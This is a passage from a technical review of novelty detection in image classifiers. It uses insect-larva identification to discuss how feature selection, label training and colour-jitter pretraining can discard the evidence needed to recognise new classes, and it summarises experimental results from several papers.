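| 0.5 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 | 95.4% | 97.9% |
| 2 | 68.3% | 51.6% |
| 4 | 38.3% | 17.0% |
| 8 | 19.7% | 7.9% |

With a standard deviation of 4, the ceiling is 5% + 38.3%, or 43.3%. The rule detects far less of C than that, partly because it has to flag unusual colours in both directions. Nobody knew in advance how C would differ. A rule that flagged only high values would detect 26% of C. Even that rule falls short of the ceiling, because with these curves a rule's detection rate exceeds its false alarm rate by the full 38.3 points only when it rejects 31% of the known larvae.

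A feature can score zero in feature selection because it is constant, or because it varies a lot but in a way unrelated to the labels. Every insect in a collection has six legs, so counting legs does not help to name them, but an animal with eight legs is certainly something else. The shade of a larva that darkens after each moult may be just as useless for naming, and an unusual shade is only weak evidence of a new category.

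The selection score does not distinguish these cases, but the builder can, by checking how much each feature varies within each known class in the training data. Unfortunately, a routine first step in preparing data is to delete columns that hardly vary, which removes the features most likely to give a clear signal of novelty.

A feature that is constant across the known classes may still fail to detect a new one. Counting legs would detect a mite but not a new species of stonefly. A feature can also look constant because the sample is small. If 100 specimens all share a value, as many as 3% of the population could still differ from it (at the usual 95% confidence level). The feature may also be constant only because of the equipment. If the same lamp lit every photograph, the detector will reject everything once someone changes the lamp.

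### Features that vary together

Sometimes a combination of features is nearly constant even though no single feature is. Suppose body length and leg length, each measured in standard deviations from its mean, have a correlation of 0.9 among the larvae of a known species. The larvae vary a lot in overall size, with a variance of 1.9 along the direction in which both lengths increase together. They vary little in proportion, with a variance of 0.1 along the direction in which one length increases and the other decreases.

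A larva of a new species has a body of normal length and legs one standard deviation longer than usual, so neither length is remarkable. It differs from the average larva by 0.71 units in both size and proportion, but that is half a standard deviation in size and 2.2 standard deviations in proportion, so its proportions distinguish it from known species.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds such directions automatically by rotating the features into uncorrelated directions and ranking them by how much the data vary along each. People usually use it to shrink the data, keeping the high-variance directions and discarding the rest. Tax and Müller (2003), in *Feature Extraction for One-Class Classification*, showed that this is often the wrong choice when only the known class has examples, because the low-variance directions are the most informative. They also found a trade-off between bias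 and variance, since discarding directions loses evidence but keeping more of them means estimating more quantities from limited data.

Whether a low-variance direction is better for detecting a change depends on how the feature means move. For two correlated features, Tveten (2019), in *Which principal components are most sensitive to distributional changes?*, compared the distribution along each direction before and after a change. If the features are positively correlated, the low-variance direction is more sensitive when only one mean changes or when the two means move by equal amounts in opposite directions. The high-variance direction is more sensitive when both means rise equally. A new species that is bigger than the known ones but has the same proportions does not differ from them along the low-variance direction.

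A feature's spread can also change. If one feature becomes more variable, the low-variance direction is more sensitive to the change, but if one becomes less variable, the high-variance direction usually is. Tveten then simulated data with 20 and 100 features, applying 1,000 random changes to each of 1,000 random correlation patterns. Low-variance directions were more sensitive on average, but results varied greatly across patterns and changes.

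Nobody knows how a novel class will differ, so a sensible score uses every direction and allows for the spread along each one, as the Mahalanobis distance does. It divides the movement along each direction by the standard deviation in that direction, squares the results, adds them up and takes the square root. For the long-legged larva the distance is 2.3, and nearly all of that comes from proportion.

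A detector without this scaling can mislead about which directions matter. In a simulation with 30 correlated variables, *Detection of cybersecurity attacks through analysis of web browsing activities* (2021) reports worse detection for shifts along the main directions than along the minor ones, even though the shifts along the main directions were proportional to the spread there. The Mahalanobis distance treats shifts of the same number of standard deviations alike in every direction, so the result may be due as much to the detector as to the directions.

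### Tests on photographs

*Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (Rippel, Mertens and Merhof, 2020) compares high- and low-variance directions in factory inspection. It uses MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of 15 kinds of objects and materials, such as screws, cables and leather. The training photographs show only flawless items, while the test photographs include defects such as scratches, dents and missing parts.

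They took features from a neural network trained to classify everyday photographs, fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the features of the flawless items, and used the Mahalanobis distance as the novelty score. They then repeated the test with only some of the directions in feature space. The table gives the AUROC for the best single level of the network and for the sum of the scores from all nine levels.

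| Directions kept | Best level | All levels |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.967 | 0.948 |
| High-variance, with 99% of the variance | 0.934 | 0.896 |
| High-variance, with 95% of the variance | 0.871 | 0.822 |
| Low-variance, with 1% of the variance | 0.961 | 0.956 |
| Low-variance, with 0.1% of the variance | 0.945 | 0.955 |
| Low-variance, with 0.01% of the variance | 0.896 | 0.940 |

The directions holding 1% of the variance detected defects better than those holding the other 99%. The gap at the best level was 0.027, only a little more than the larger of the two standard errors (0.010 and 0.021), but the 1% set did better at all nine levels. At the best level, the smallest set in the table kept on average fewer than 16 of 272 directions and 0.01% of the variance, but did slightly better than the directions holding 95% of the variance.

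The low-variance directions made it harder to set a threshold. In a test with a smaller network, Rippel and colleagues set thresholds from theory, aiming for 0.3% false alarms. The high-variance directions gave 5.8% false alarms and detected 66.1% of the defects, while the low-variance ones gave 18.9% and detected 83.2%. This is probably because a small sample tends to understate the smallest spreads, which makes ordinary new items look far from normal. With a stricter threshold, the low-variance directions gave 6.8% false alarms and detected 74.4% of the defects, so they still detected more than the high-variance ones at a similar false alarm rate.

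However, this experiment provides little evidence about feature selection. Each kind of object had its own detector, so no detector had to sort objects into known classes, and nobody measured whether the low-variance directions would have been useless for sorting.

In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) measured how useful one network's features were for both sorting known classes and detecting new ones. They trained the network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, took the 512 features from its final stage and rotated them with PCA. A simple classifier was 94.1% accurate with all 512 directions and equally accurate with only the first nine. With only the other 503, it was 20.5% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing. Someone choosing directions by removing them and checking accuracy could have deleted those 503 without any measured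 loss.

Kamoi and Kobayashi then tested novelty detection with photographs of house numbers as the novel class. The 503 directions alone gave an AUROC of 0.939, the same as all 512. In a second version, which measured distances from the nearest class mean and applied PCA after subtracting that mean, directions 10 to 512 gave 0.941 and the first nine gave 0.881. This is the closest test of the second premise on real data, and the results support the premise. The directions that contributed almost nothing to sorting were enough to detect the novel class, and they detected it better than the nine that explained most of the variance.

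Still, 0.881 is far from chance, so the directions that help with sorting also held much of the evidence. House numbers look very different from the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, and a subtler novel class might give a different result. The test also compares 503 directions with nine, which favours the larger group if each direction holds only a little of the evidence.

The two kinds of evidence can also complement each other. Kamoi and Kobayashi combined a Mahalanobis score that ignores the class labels with ODIN, a score based on the classifier's confidence. One test used a network trained on 100 classes and novel images from a collection not used to tune the detector. ODIN alone reached an AUROC of 0.682, the Mahalanobis score 0.741, and the combination 0.863. On a second collection, the figures were 0.663, 0.716 and 0.845, respectively.

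### Low variance is only a rough guide

In *Heuristic Hyperparameter Choice for Image Anomaly Detection*, Jiang, Bertoldo and Decencière (2023) later used the factory photographs to look for a rule for choosing how many low-variance directions to keep. They tried every possible number and found that the best one varied with the kind of object and the level of the network. None of their rules predicted it reliably. One based on the ratios between successive variances worked well for tiles and zippers but kept too many directions for carpets and grids. A rule that used artificial defects, painted onto photographs of flawless items, looked more promising than one that checked whether the flawless data followed a normal distribution.

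Gula and Bertoldo (2023), in *Gaussian Image Anomaly Detection with Greedy Eigencomponent Selection*, selected directions by how much they improved detection rather than by variance. At each step, their program added the direction that most improved the AUROC on the test photographs, including those with defects. With 30 to 40 directions, it beat the best sets chosen by high or low variance. For some objects, including bottles and hazelnuts, fewer than ten directions gave nearly perfect detection. Gula and Bertoldo deliberately selected the directions using the same photographs on which they measured the program's success, so these scores are too optimistic. But the results suggest that many low-variance directions are irrelevant and that some useful directions have higher variance.

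The advantage carried over poorly when the program chose directions using one type of defect and Gula and Bertoldo tested them on the other types. This resembles BugID's problem, with known defects in place of known species.

### When detection is learnable at all

A large total variation distance means that some rule can detect the novel class well, but we still have to find that rule without examples of the class. Suppose a new species D has a mean colour of 0, like A and B, but a standard deviation of only 0.1. The distance in colour between D and the known species is about 80%. Yet the rule that flags colours beyond 1.96 in either direction, which caught 97.9% of C, catches practically none of D. A rule that flags the colours closest to 0, in a range that includes 5% of known larvae, would catch 47% of D and practically none of C.

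The training data are the same in both cases, so they cannot determine which rule to use. Most novelty detectors rely on the assumption that novel objects lie where known ones are rare. Even with this assumption, it is hard to decide how tightly the boundary should fit in each feature direction, because examples of one class support it from only one side (Tax and Duin, 2001).

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied the general form of this difficulty in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on known classes, approaches the best rule available to it as the training data grow. The algorithm must do so at a guaranteed rate for every combination of known and novel distributions considered.

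Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable in this sense if those combinations include any in which known and novel objects overlap in the features. Dropping a feature can create such an overlap, as dropping colour does for B and C, and adding a feature can remove it.

Removing the overlap is not always enough. Fang and colleagues prove that, for detectors built from standard fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the features can take a finite number of values. In that case, enough training data will eventually include every value that a known class can produce, and the detector can reject all the others. Digital photographs meet this condition, but even a greyscale image of 16 by 16 pixels has 256 to the power of 256 possible versions, far more than any real training set could cover.

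*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) relaxes the strict demand for one guaranteed rate by letting the amount of data needed depend on the case. Several of the negative results then become positive, but others remain, including some for cases where known and novel objects do not overlap.

More favourable results need narrower assumptions. Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable for images when the novel ones differ clearly from the known ones in both content and style. That condition fits house numbers among animals and vehicles better than it fits a new stonefly species among known ones. They conclude that we shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Anyone who adds colour to a stonefly detector still has to assume something about how the colours of new species will differ from those of known species.

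## How networks trained on labels drop features by themselves

The Oregon State team chose BugID's descriptors by hand, and those descriptors left out colour. A modern neural network instead receives the full colour photograph and learns its own features during training. What training rewards determines how much of the photograph's information those features keep.

### The last two layers

A network that classifies images has two parts. The encoder, which is most of the network, turns the image into a list of numbers called the feature vector. In the example from Dietterich's 2024 talk it has 1,024 numbers, none of them negative. The final layer then computes a class score, or logit, for each known class *k*:

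score of *k* = *w*₁ₖ*z*₁ + *w*₂ₖ*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₂₄,ₖ*z*₁₀₂₄

Here *z*ⱼ is the value of feature *j*, and *w*ⱼₖ is the weight of that feature for class *k*. The network turns the scores into probabilities using softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. For example, scores of 9, 5 and 5 give the first class a probability of 96.5%, and so do 4, 0 and 0.

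Training adjusts the encoder and the weights together to make the correct label more probable. The usual measure of error, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. If *p*ₖ is the probability of class *k*, and *y*ₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, then the error changes with feature *j* at the rate

*w*ⱼ₁(*p*₁ − *y*₁) + *w*ⱼ₂(*p*₂ − *y*₂) + …

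This sum is the only training signal that an image's label gives the encoder about feature *j*. It is zero if the feature has the same weight for every class, including a weight of zero, because the differences *p*ₖ − *y*ₖ add up to zero. It is also close to zero once the network is nearly certain of the right answer. If brightness patterns are enough to identify *Yoraperla*, the labels then provide almost no training signal for learning its colour.

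Training on the labels gives the encoder no reason to keep colour or to remove it. But many training recipes shrink all the weights slightly at each step, which gradually weakens any feature that doesn't help predict the labels.

In *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, Garrepalli (2022) expects a classifier to work by removing information until little more than the class remains, because a class takes far fewer bits to specify than an image. Naming one of *K* classes takes log₂ *K* bits, rounded up, so BugID's 54 groups need 6 bits. A colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels takes up 24,576 bits before compression.

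A network may lose far fewer features than it could without hurting its classification. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment, the 503 directions not needed for classification survived training and still held evidence of novelty.

### When different images get the same features

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, give a small example of how bad the loss can be. They trained a network to sort points in a plane into two classes, each a round cluster, and then gave it a grid of unrelated points. The encoder squashed the plane onto a single line. One point from an empty region landed on top of a known class.

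Feature collapse occurs when the encoder maps novel inputs to the same place in feature space as known ones. The encoder's features then limit detection, just as shape did in the example of species A, B and C.

They also tested two kinds of image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the novel inputs. For each kind, they compared an ordinary encoder with one constrained to prevent collapse.

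| Classifier | Encoder | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC for novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.498 |
| SV-DKL | Constrained | 95.7% | 0.959 |
| GPDNN | Ordinary | 93.7% | 0.876 |
| GPDNN | Constrained | 95.6% | 0.958 |

With an ordinary encoder, SV-DKL correctly classified nearly 94% of images from the known categories, but its uncertainty estimates were no better than guessing for detecting images of house numbers.

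When an input moves by some distance, the constraint requires its features to move by at least a fixed multiple of that distance, which prevents collapse, and by at most a larger multiple, which keeps tiny input changes from causing large feature changes. The researchers approximated this by adding each block's input to its output and by limiting how much any layer can stretch its input.

The ordinary and constrained encoders also had different designs, which may account for part of the improvement. The explanation of why training causes collapse applies only to deep kernel learning, which both classifiers use. This method replaces the usual final layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. The method's training objective includes a penalty that shrinks as the features line up, so it actively rewards collapse. Softmax training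 has no such penalty, though the labels still don't prevent collapse.

The constraint also does not guarantee features that are useful for finding new species. It preserves distances between images, and two photographs of one larva in different poses may differ in more pixels than photographs of two species in the same pose.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found a related failure in ordinary classifiers. They changed the part of an image that determines its class while keeping the network's hidden activations the same. Most research on fooling networks does the reverse, looking for changes too small to matter to a person that still change the network's answer. They could do this to almost any image in two datasets, one of handwritten digits and the other ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They call the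 fault excessive invariance and blame it partly on cross-entropy.

Surprisingly, the lost content was relevant to the labels. This probably happens because training images contain several clues to their class, and once a network has learned some of them, learning the rest helps it little. Jacobsen and colleagues constructed their altered images deliberately, so the result shows what a network can miss but not how often such cases would occur in a real stream or street.

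A common defence, training a network to give the same answer whenever an image changes by less than a set amount, can make the fault worse. Some changes within that limit alter what the image shows. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that networks trained this way were more vulnerable to such changes than undefended ones.

### How much evidence the features still hold

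Detection may be poor because the features lack evidence of novelty or because the novelty score does not use it. Garrepalli's experiments distinguish these causes. Dietterich presented the work in a 2021 talk, using BugID as the motivation.

The main test used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Garrepalli trained a network on 80 of the classes, kept the other 20 as novel, and repeated the experiment with five random choices of the 20.

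| Novelty score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Highest class score (low means novel) | 0.717 |
| Spread of the class probabilities (entropy) | 0.681 |
| Highest class probability (low means novel) | 0.675 |
| Isolation forest | 0.510 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.441 |

The last two methods look for unusual feature vectors. An isolation forest makes random cuts through the feature space and counts how many it takes to separate an image from all the others, since an unusual image should need few. The local outlier factor compares an image's distance from its nearest neighbours with their distances from their own neighbours. Both are well-established tools for data with a few meaningful measurements. Here, though, one was close to guessing and the other was worse than guessing, tending to rate the novel images as more ordinary than the known ones.

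To test whether the network's features held the evidence, Garrepalli trained an "oracle" detector on them, using labelled examples of both the known and the novel classes. No real detector could have labelled examples of the novel classes, but if the oracle does well, the features must hold the evidence. In a further test, the network itself learned from the novel classes before the oracle used its features. Garrepalli repeated everything on CIFAR-10 with six known classes and four novel ones. The table gives the result of the better of two oracle detectors for each collection.

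| Detector and features | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class score, network trained on known classes | 0.717 | 0.776 |
| Oracle, network trained on known classes | 0.803 | 0.905 |
| Oracle, network trained on all classes | 0.822 | 0.987 |

The first increase in each column comes from evidence that was in the features but that the class score did not use. The second comes from evidence missing from the features. Because the first increase is larger in both columns, Garrepalli concludes that research should focus on better scores.

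That conclusion is premature, because the oracle's advantage came from having examples of the novel classes. Without them, nobody knows which differences in the features to look for, as species C and D showed, so part of the first step may be impossible for any practical score to achieve. The second step is also uncertain, because Garrepalli describes training the last network on all the data, including the test images, which would make its features look better than they are. A poor oracle result is also weaker evidence than a good one, since a different detector might have found evidence that this one missed.

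In a variation on the experiment, Garrepalli gave the network a second output, which had to reconstruct the original image from the feature vector. On CIFAR-10, this raised the oracle's AUROC from 0.905 to 0.983, almost the level of the network trained on every class. Accuracy on the known classes was 88%, compared with about 86% for most of the other networks. The network could therefore represent much more evidence of novelty than it learned from labels alone.

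The practical score, the highest class score, improved only from 0.776 to 0.787. Training on image reconstruction did not work as a substitute for labels either. A network trained only to reconstruct CIFAR-10 images reached at most 0.61 with its reconstruction error as the novelty score.

### Missing the familiar

In 2022, Dietterich and Alex Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis to explain why the highest class score works when established outlier detectors fail on the same features. They argue that the score detects novelty mainly through the absence of familiar features and hardly at all through the presence of new ones.

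Part of the evidence comes from where a network places novel images in its feature space. In one experiment, a network with 384 features was trained on six of the CIFAR-10 classes and then shown all ten. Training had pulled the known classes away from the centre of the space into six clusters. Most of the novel images stayed near the centre, and others landed among the clusters. An image of a known class had about ten features with values above 1, compared with about six for a novel image. A method that looks for outliers in this space is therefore looking for novel images in the wrong place, which may be why the local outlier factor did worse than chance.

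The background could also have explained why fewer features were active, so Dietterich and Guyer tested whether the missing features belonged to the object. Using photographs with outlines drawn around the objects, they trained a network on eight kinds of object, including aeroplanes, dogs and trains, and treated seven other kinds as novel. They then blurred the object in each photograph, left the background sharp, and measured how every feature changed. Features that weakened are presence features, and features that strengthened are absence features. Either kind can have a positive or a negative weight for a given class, which gives four types.

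| Type | Effect of blurring on the feature | Weight for the class | Effect on the class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | Weaker | Positive | Falls |
| Negative presence | Weaker | Negative | Rises |
| Positive absence | Stronger | Positive | Rises |
| Negative absence | Stronger | Negative | Falls |

If the hypothesis is right, a novel object should affect the score much as blurring does. Across 857 novel images, positive presence features accounted for nearly all the variation in the novelty score. In the image with the strongest novelty signal, the four feature types together put the class score 7.5 below its average for that class, and positive presence features accounted for 6.2 of that.

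The experiment identified feature types by blurring known objects, so it would have counted a feature that responds only to novel objects as neutral. This hardly weakens the result, because such a feature is inactive in every training image, and training on the labels therefore wouldn't give it a useful weight in the final layer.

### The winged elephant

Dietterich gives the example of an elephant with wings. The network would still recognise it as an elephant, because wings don't affect the elephant score. To use invented numbers, suppose the elephant score has a weight of 3 for trunks, 2 for large ears and 0 for wings, and the detector rejects anything whose highest class score is below 6. Assume also that elephant is the highest-scoring class each time.

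| Image | Trunk | Ears | Wings | Elephant score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary elephant | 2 | 2 | 0 | 10 | Accepted |
| Elephant with wings | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | Accepted |
| Elephant with its trunk behind a tree | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | Rejected |
| Unfamiliar animal with a short snout | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | Rejected |

The detector correctly flags the unfamiliar animal, but it would flag the half-hidden elephant for the same reason. When Dietterich and Guyer tested this weakness on photographs, the AUROC was 0.671 with the known objects intact and 0.540 with them blurred. They also expect the detector to miss a novel object that shares a picture with a familiar one, because the familiar object is enough to keep the score high. They predicted, too, that small deliberate changes to an image can easily raise its class scores, which Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues later confirmed in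 *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023).

The table includes a feature for wings, which is irrelevant only because its weight is zero. If no known class has wings, the encoder may never learn a wing feature at all. A better score could help when the feature exists but has zero weight, but not when the encoder never learned it.

Dietterich concludes that a detector needs distances, or the joint distribution of the features, to notice something extra. So far, distances have done badly on this kind of problem. When he and Guyer tested novel classes from the same collection as the known ones, the Mahalanobis distance got an AUROC of 0.597 on CIFAR-10 and 0.540 on CIFAR-100, against 0.883 and 0.757 for the highest class score. Kamoi and Kobayashi's 0.939 for the same kind of distance came from the much easier test with house numbers, which are from a different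 collection.

Training on extra labels helped more. Dietterich and Guyer's CIFAR-100 test used ten known and ten novel classes. When they also trained the network to name the remaining 80, the AUROC of the highest score among the ten known classes rose from 0.757 to 0.886, because the encoder had to learn features that the first ten classes did not require. The Mahalanobis distance still reached only 0.588, so even with the richer features, the detector was mostly responding to the absence of familiar ones.

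### Better classifiers are better detectors

*Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) found that classifiers that were more accurate on known classes were also better at detecting novel ones. Across three methods trained on the standard test collections, accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for novel ones had a correlation of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. The opposite might be expected if training on labels throws away what novelty detection needs.

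They then used that finding to improve a plain classifier by training it for longer, varying the training images more, and softening the labels slightly so that the network was not trained toward complete certainty. With the highest class score as the detector, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.936, compared with 0.677 for the baseline used in earlier papers. On TinyImageNet, which is harder and has 20 known classes and 180 novel ones, AUROC rose from 0.577 to 0.830, higher than the purpose-built methods had reported. Most of the improvement came from the training, since using the highest class probability instead did nearly as well, at 0.901 and 0.827.

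Vaze and colleagues explain the link through calibration. A classifier is calibrated if the answers it gives a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. With unlimited data, minimising cross-entropy produces a calibrated classifier. A more accurate network is probably better calibrated, so its low probabilities should be a better sign that something is wrong.

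But calibration only constrains the probabilities a classifier gives for inputs from known classes. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (Lang, 2024) describes a "familiarity trap", in which networks confidently mistake novel classes for very similar known ones.

Some of the 0.95 also reflects the choice of collections. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and easy to tell from new digits, while TinyImageNet is hard in both respects, so pooling them produces a correlation even if accuracy has no effect on detection. Pooling can't explain the improvement from retraining on a single collection, or the results on ImageNet, where Vaze and colleagues compared different networks on the same 1,000 known classes. The correlation was 0.63 for novel classes far from the known ones in meaning and 0.88 for closer ones. Within one family of networks, it was at least 0.99 for both.

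The relationship is real and fits the familiarity hypothesis well. A network that recognises known objects more reliably should also show a clearer drop in score when their features are missing. This helps when novel classes lack some of the features that the labels require.

Higher accuracy on species A and B doesn't help a classifier detect species C, which differs from B only in colour, because that accuracy doesn't depend on colour. Suppose one classifier uses shape badly and misnames 20% of the known larvae, while another uses it perfectly and misnames 2.3%. Both have an AUROC of 0.5 for telling C from B.

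Tests come closer to this situation when the novel classes closely resemble the known ones. Vaze and colleagues trained a network on 100 bird species and ranked other species by how many visible attributes, such as bill shape or breast colour, they shared with a known one. The AUROC was 0.883 for novel species that shared few attributes and 0.793 for those that shared more. For types of aircraft, the figures were 0.907 and 0.823. Resemblance to a known class makes detection hard, while the number of new classes matters little. On ImageNet, moving from distant classes to close ones lowered the AUROC by about 0.06, while increasing the number of novel classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by only about 0.006.

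Even these tests do not isolate features that the labels never need, since a bird's bill and breast also help to tell known species apart. Garrepalli's experiment with a network that reconstructs its input images comes closest. That network was about two percentage points more accurate than the others, a gain barely larger than the variation between them, but its features held much more evidence of novelty. The networks' accuracies gave little reason to expect such a large difference.

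### Recovering what small weights suppress

If the network has a feature for wings but the elephant score gives it no weight, the evidence is still available just before the final layer. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) try to recover it in *COSTARR*. Their attenuation hypothesis is that training produces many small weights because each class must ignore features that matter for other classes. These small weights help the network name inputs, but they also suppress information that could separate known inputs from novel ones.

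COSTARR is a calculation added to a finished network, which needs no retraining:

1. The program takes the class with the highest score.
2. It multiplies each feature by that class's weight and keeps the products separate instead of adding them up.
3. It joins the original features and the products into one long list.
4. It compares this list with the average list for correctly classified training images of the class. The measure is the cosine of the angle between the two, rescaled so that it runs from 0 to 1.
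5. It multiplies the result by the class score, also rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A low final value means that the input is probably novel or misnamed.

In the invented example, the ordinary elephant serves as the average for its class. Its features are 2, 2 and 0, and its products are 6, 4 and 0. The winged elephant has the same products and class score, but its features are 2, 2 and 2, so the similarity in step 4 is 0.984 instead of 1. The drop is small because the unchanged products dominate the comparison. With the original features alone, the similarity would be 0.908.

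Rabinowitz and colleagues tested the method on five networks that recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They give most weight to NINCO, a set of novel images that other researchers assembled to avoid overlap with those classes. They report that the ImageNet sets of novel classes from Vaze and colleagues overlap with the known classes by more than 40%. This overlap probably weakened the ImageNet correlations above, because a more accurate network would rightly be confident about a familiar object, and the test would count that as a failure to detect a new class.

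The next table shows accuracy over known and novel images together, with the threshold fixed beforehand. PostMax was the best earlier method of this kind.

| Network | Highest class score | Highest probability | PostMax | COSTARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.641 | 0.675 | 0.623 | 0.693 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.692 | 0.707 | 0.714 | 0.744 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 0.732 | 0.734 | 0.755 | 0.756 |
| ViT-H | 0.721 | 0.737 | 0.749 | 0.780 |
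| Hiera-H | 0.723 | 0.744 | 0.758 | 0.788 |

COSTARR was the most accurate on every network. Its lead over the best alternative in the table was about 0.03 on three networks, 0.018 on ResNet-50 and almost zero on ConvNeXtV2-H. It also led on three other sets of novel images, and the researchers found its overall advantage statistically significant. They set the threshold using novel images from another collection, which BugID's builders chose not to do.

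It is less certain whether the gains come from suppressed features. Rabinowitz and colleagues removed parts of the method and measured performance over all thresholds, again combining how well it named known images with how well it rejected novel ones. These are the results on NINCO.

| Version | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXtV2-H | Hiera-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products only | 0.365 | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Original features only | 0.681 | 0.773 | 0.809 |
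| Both, without the class score | 0.690 | 0.775 | 0.809 |
| Full COSTARR | 0.699 | 0.782 | 0.812 |

If the small weights were hiding most of the useful evidence, the products alone should do much worse than the original features, as they do on ResNet-50. But that version also has to choose the class from the products, so some of the drop may come from misclassifying known images. On the two newer networks the difference is 0.002 or less, which suggests that comparing an image with the average for its class accounts for most of the performance with either set of numbers. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that every component is necessary, but the version without the class score slightly outperformed the full method in two of the twelve combinations of network and novel images and tied with it in another.

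The results show that comparing feature vectors can work, even though Garrepalli's two methods performed close to or below chance. Rabinowitz and colleagues used larger networks, far more known classes, and a separate average for each class, any of which could explain the difference.

COSTARR can recover only features that the encoder has learned. Rabinowitz and colleagues found that every feature they examined had a high weight for at least one class and a low weight for others. A network trained on ImageNet can have a wing feature because some of its 1,000 classes are birds. A network trained on nine kinds of stonefly has far fewer classes to learn features from, and if colour isn't needed to identify any of the nine, there may be no colour feature for COSTARR to recover. The encoder would have to learn one some other way, such as by training on a much broader collection of images.

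## Whether broad pretraining keeps what labels leave out

In his 2024 talk, Dietterich proposes to get the missing features by training on "all the data we can find". His example is a self-driving car that meets a Onewheel, a one-wheeled electric board that appears nowhere in the car's training data. He argues that a network that has learned from an enormous variety of images should already have features that can represent the board and so separate it from every known object.

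Engineers call this first, broad round of training pretraining, and the resulting network a foundation model. In Dietterich's scheme of nested regions, such a model makes the modelled universe nearly identical to the known one. Insect colour was in the known universe but not the modelled one, so pretraining, if it works, suits BugID's case well. It would help less with properties that nobody has recorded, and Dietterich warns that what such models learn may be unreliable.

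His experiment with Guyer gave the idea some support, since training on 80 extra classes made novel classes easier to detect. But those extra classes were labelled, while most pretraining uses other objectives, each of which also favours some features over others.

### Captions and altered copies

CLIP (contrastive language-image pretraining) learns from images and their captions. Training moves the features of each image towards those of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Encoding an image detail helps with this only if captions mention the detail or something that tends to occur with it. The caption "insect on a rock" does not train the network to encode how many gills the insect has.

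Self-supervised training needs no text. In a common version, a program makes two altered copies of one photograph, and the network learns to give both the same features. Dietterich's slides recommend such alterations, called augmentations, as a source of variety, but in this kind of training they also determine what the network discards. Any feature that differs between the two copies adds to the error, so training suppresses it.

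Colour jitter, a standard augmentation, randomly shifts an image's hue, saturation, brightness and contrast. The usual procedure also turns some copies grey. If one copy of a larva is brown and the other green, a feature that responds to brown makes the two copies match less well. Colour jitter therefore gives the network a reason to remove unneeded colour features, which labels do not give it.

Without this practice, a network can match two crops of a photograph by their colours alone and learn little about shape.

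### What colour jitter costs

Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022) measured the effect in *Planckian Jitter*. They trained networks without labels on the small photographs of CIFAR-100, altering the colours differently for each network, then froze the features and trained a simple classifier on them. One test used the CIFAR-100 classes, and another used 102 kinds of flower, for which colour should matter more.

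| Colour changes during training | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Flower accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 36.5% |
| Hue, saturation, brightness and contrast | 42.0% | 37.0% |
| The same plus random greyscale (usual recipe) | 59.9% | 30.0% |
| Brightness and contrast only | 31.8% | 42.0% |
| Planckian jitter | 47.3% | 42.8% |
| Features from the usual recipe and Planckian jitter, joined | 63.5% | 51.7% |

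The usual recipe of colour changes was the best single choice for CIFAR-100 and the worst for flowers. Results on flowers were worse than with no colour changes only when the recipe included random greyscale. Shifting hue and saturation still lowered the flowers score by about five points compared with changing only brightness and contrast. The researchers used one fixed random seed for training, so small differences in the table mean little.

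Planckian jitter, the proposed replacement for standard colour jitter, changes an image's colours only in ways that real lighting does, from the reddish light of a lamp to the bluish light of an overcast sky. The network still learns to ignore nuisance variation in lighting, but it is less likely to learn to ignore the colour of the object itself. For stream insects, this would help with a change of lamp but not with larvae that darken after a moult.

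The flower result reversed with larger photographs. Networks trained on ImageNet reached 93.2% with the usual recipe and 90.3% with Planckian jitter, probably because a flower's shape and texture are enough to identify it at that resolution. Planckian jitter still did better on textures (77.4% against 71.4%) and slightly better on birds (56.3% against 54.5%).

Joining the features of the two networks gave 80.5% accuracy on textures, while joining those of two networks that both used the usual recipe gave 73.5%. The extra accuracy therefore came mostly from information the usual recipe had lost, not just from having a second network.

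These tests measure sorting, so they cannot give a detection rate. The large flower photographs also show how sorting can hide a loss of colour information. A network with weak colour features can name flowers very well but have little information for detecting a new flower that differs only in colour.

### When the loss is total

Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out of Distribution Detection?*, prove that under certain conditions a network trained without labels keeps nothing that a novelty detector could use. Suppose an image *x* consists of two statistically independent parts, *x*₁ and *x*₂, such as shape and colour in the example of species A and B. The training task *y*₁ depends only on *x*₁. Training looks for features *z* that minimise

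*I*(*x*; *z*) − *β* *I*(*z*; *y*₁)

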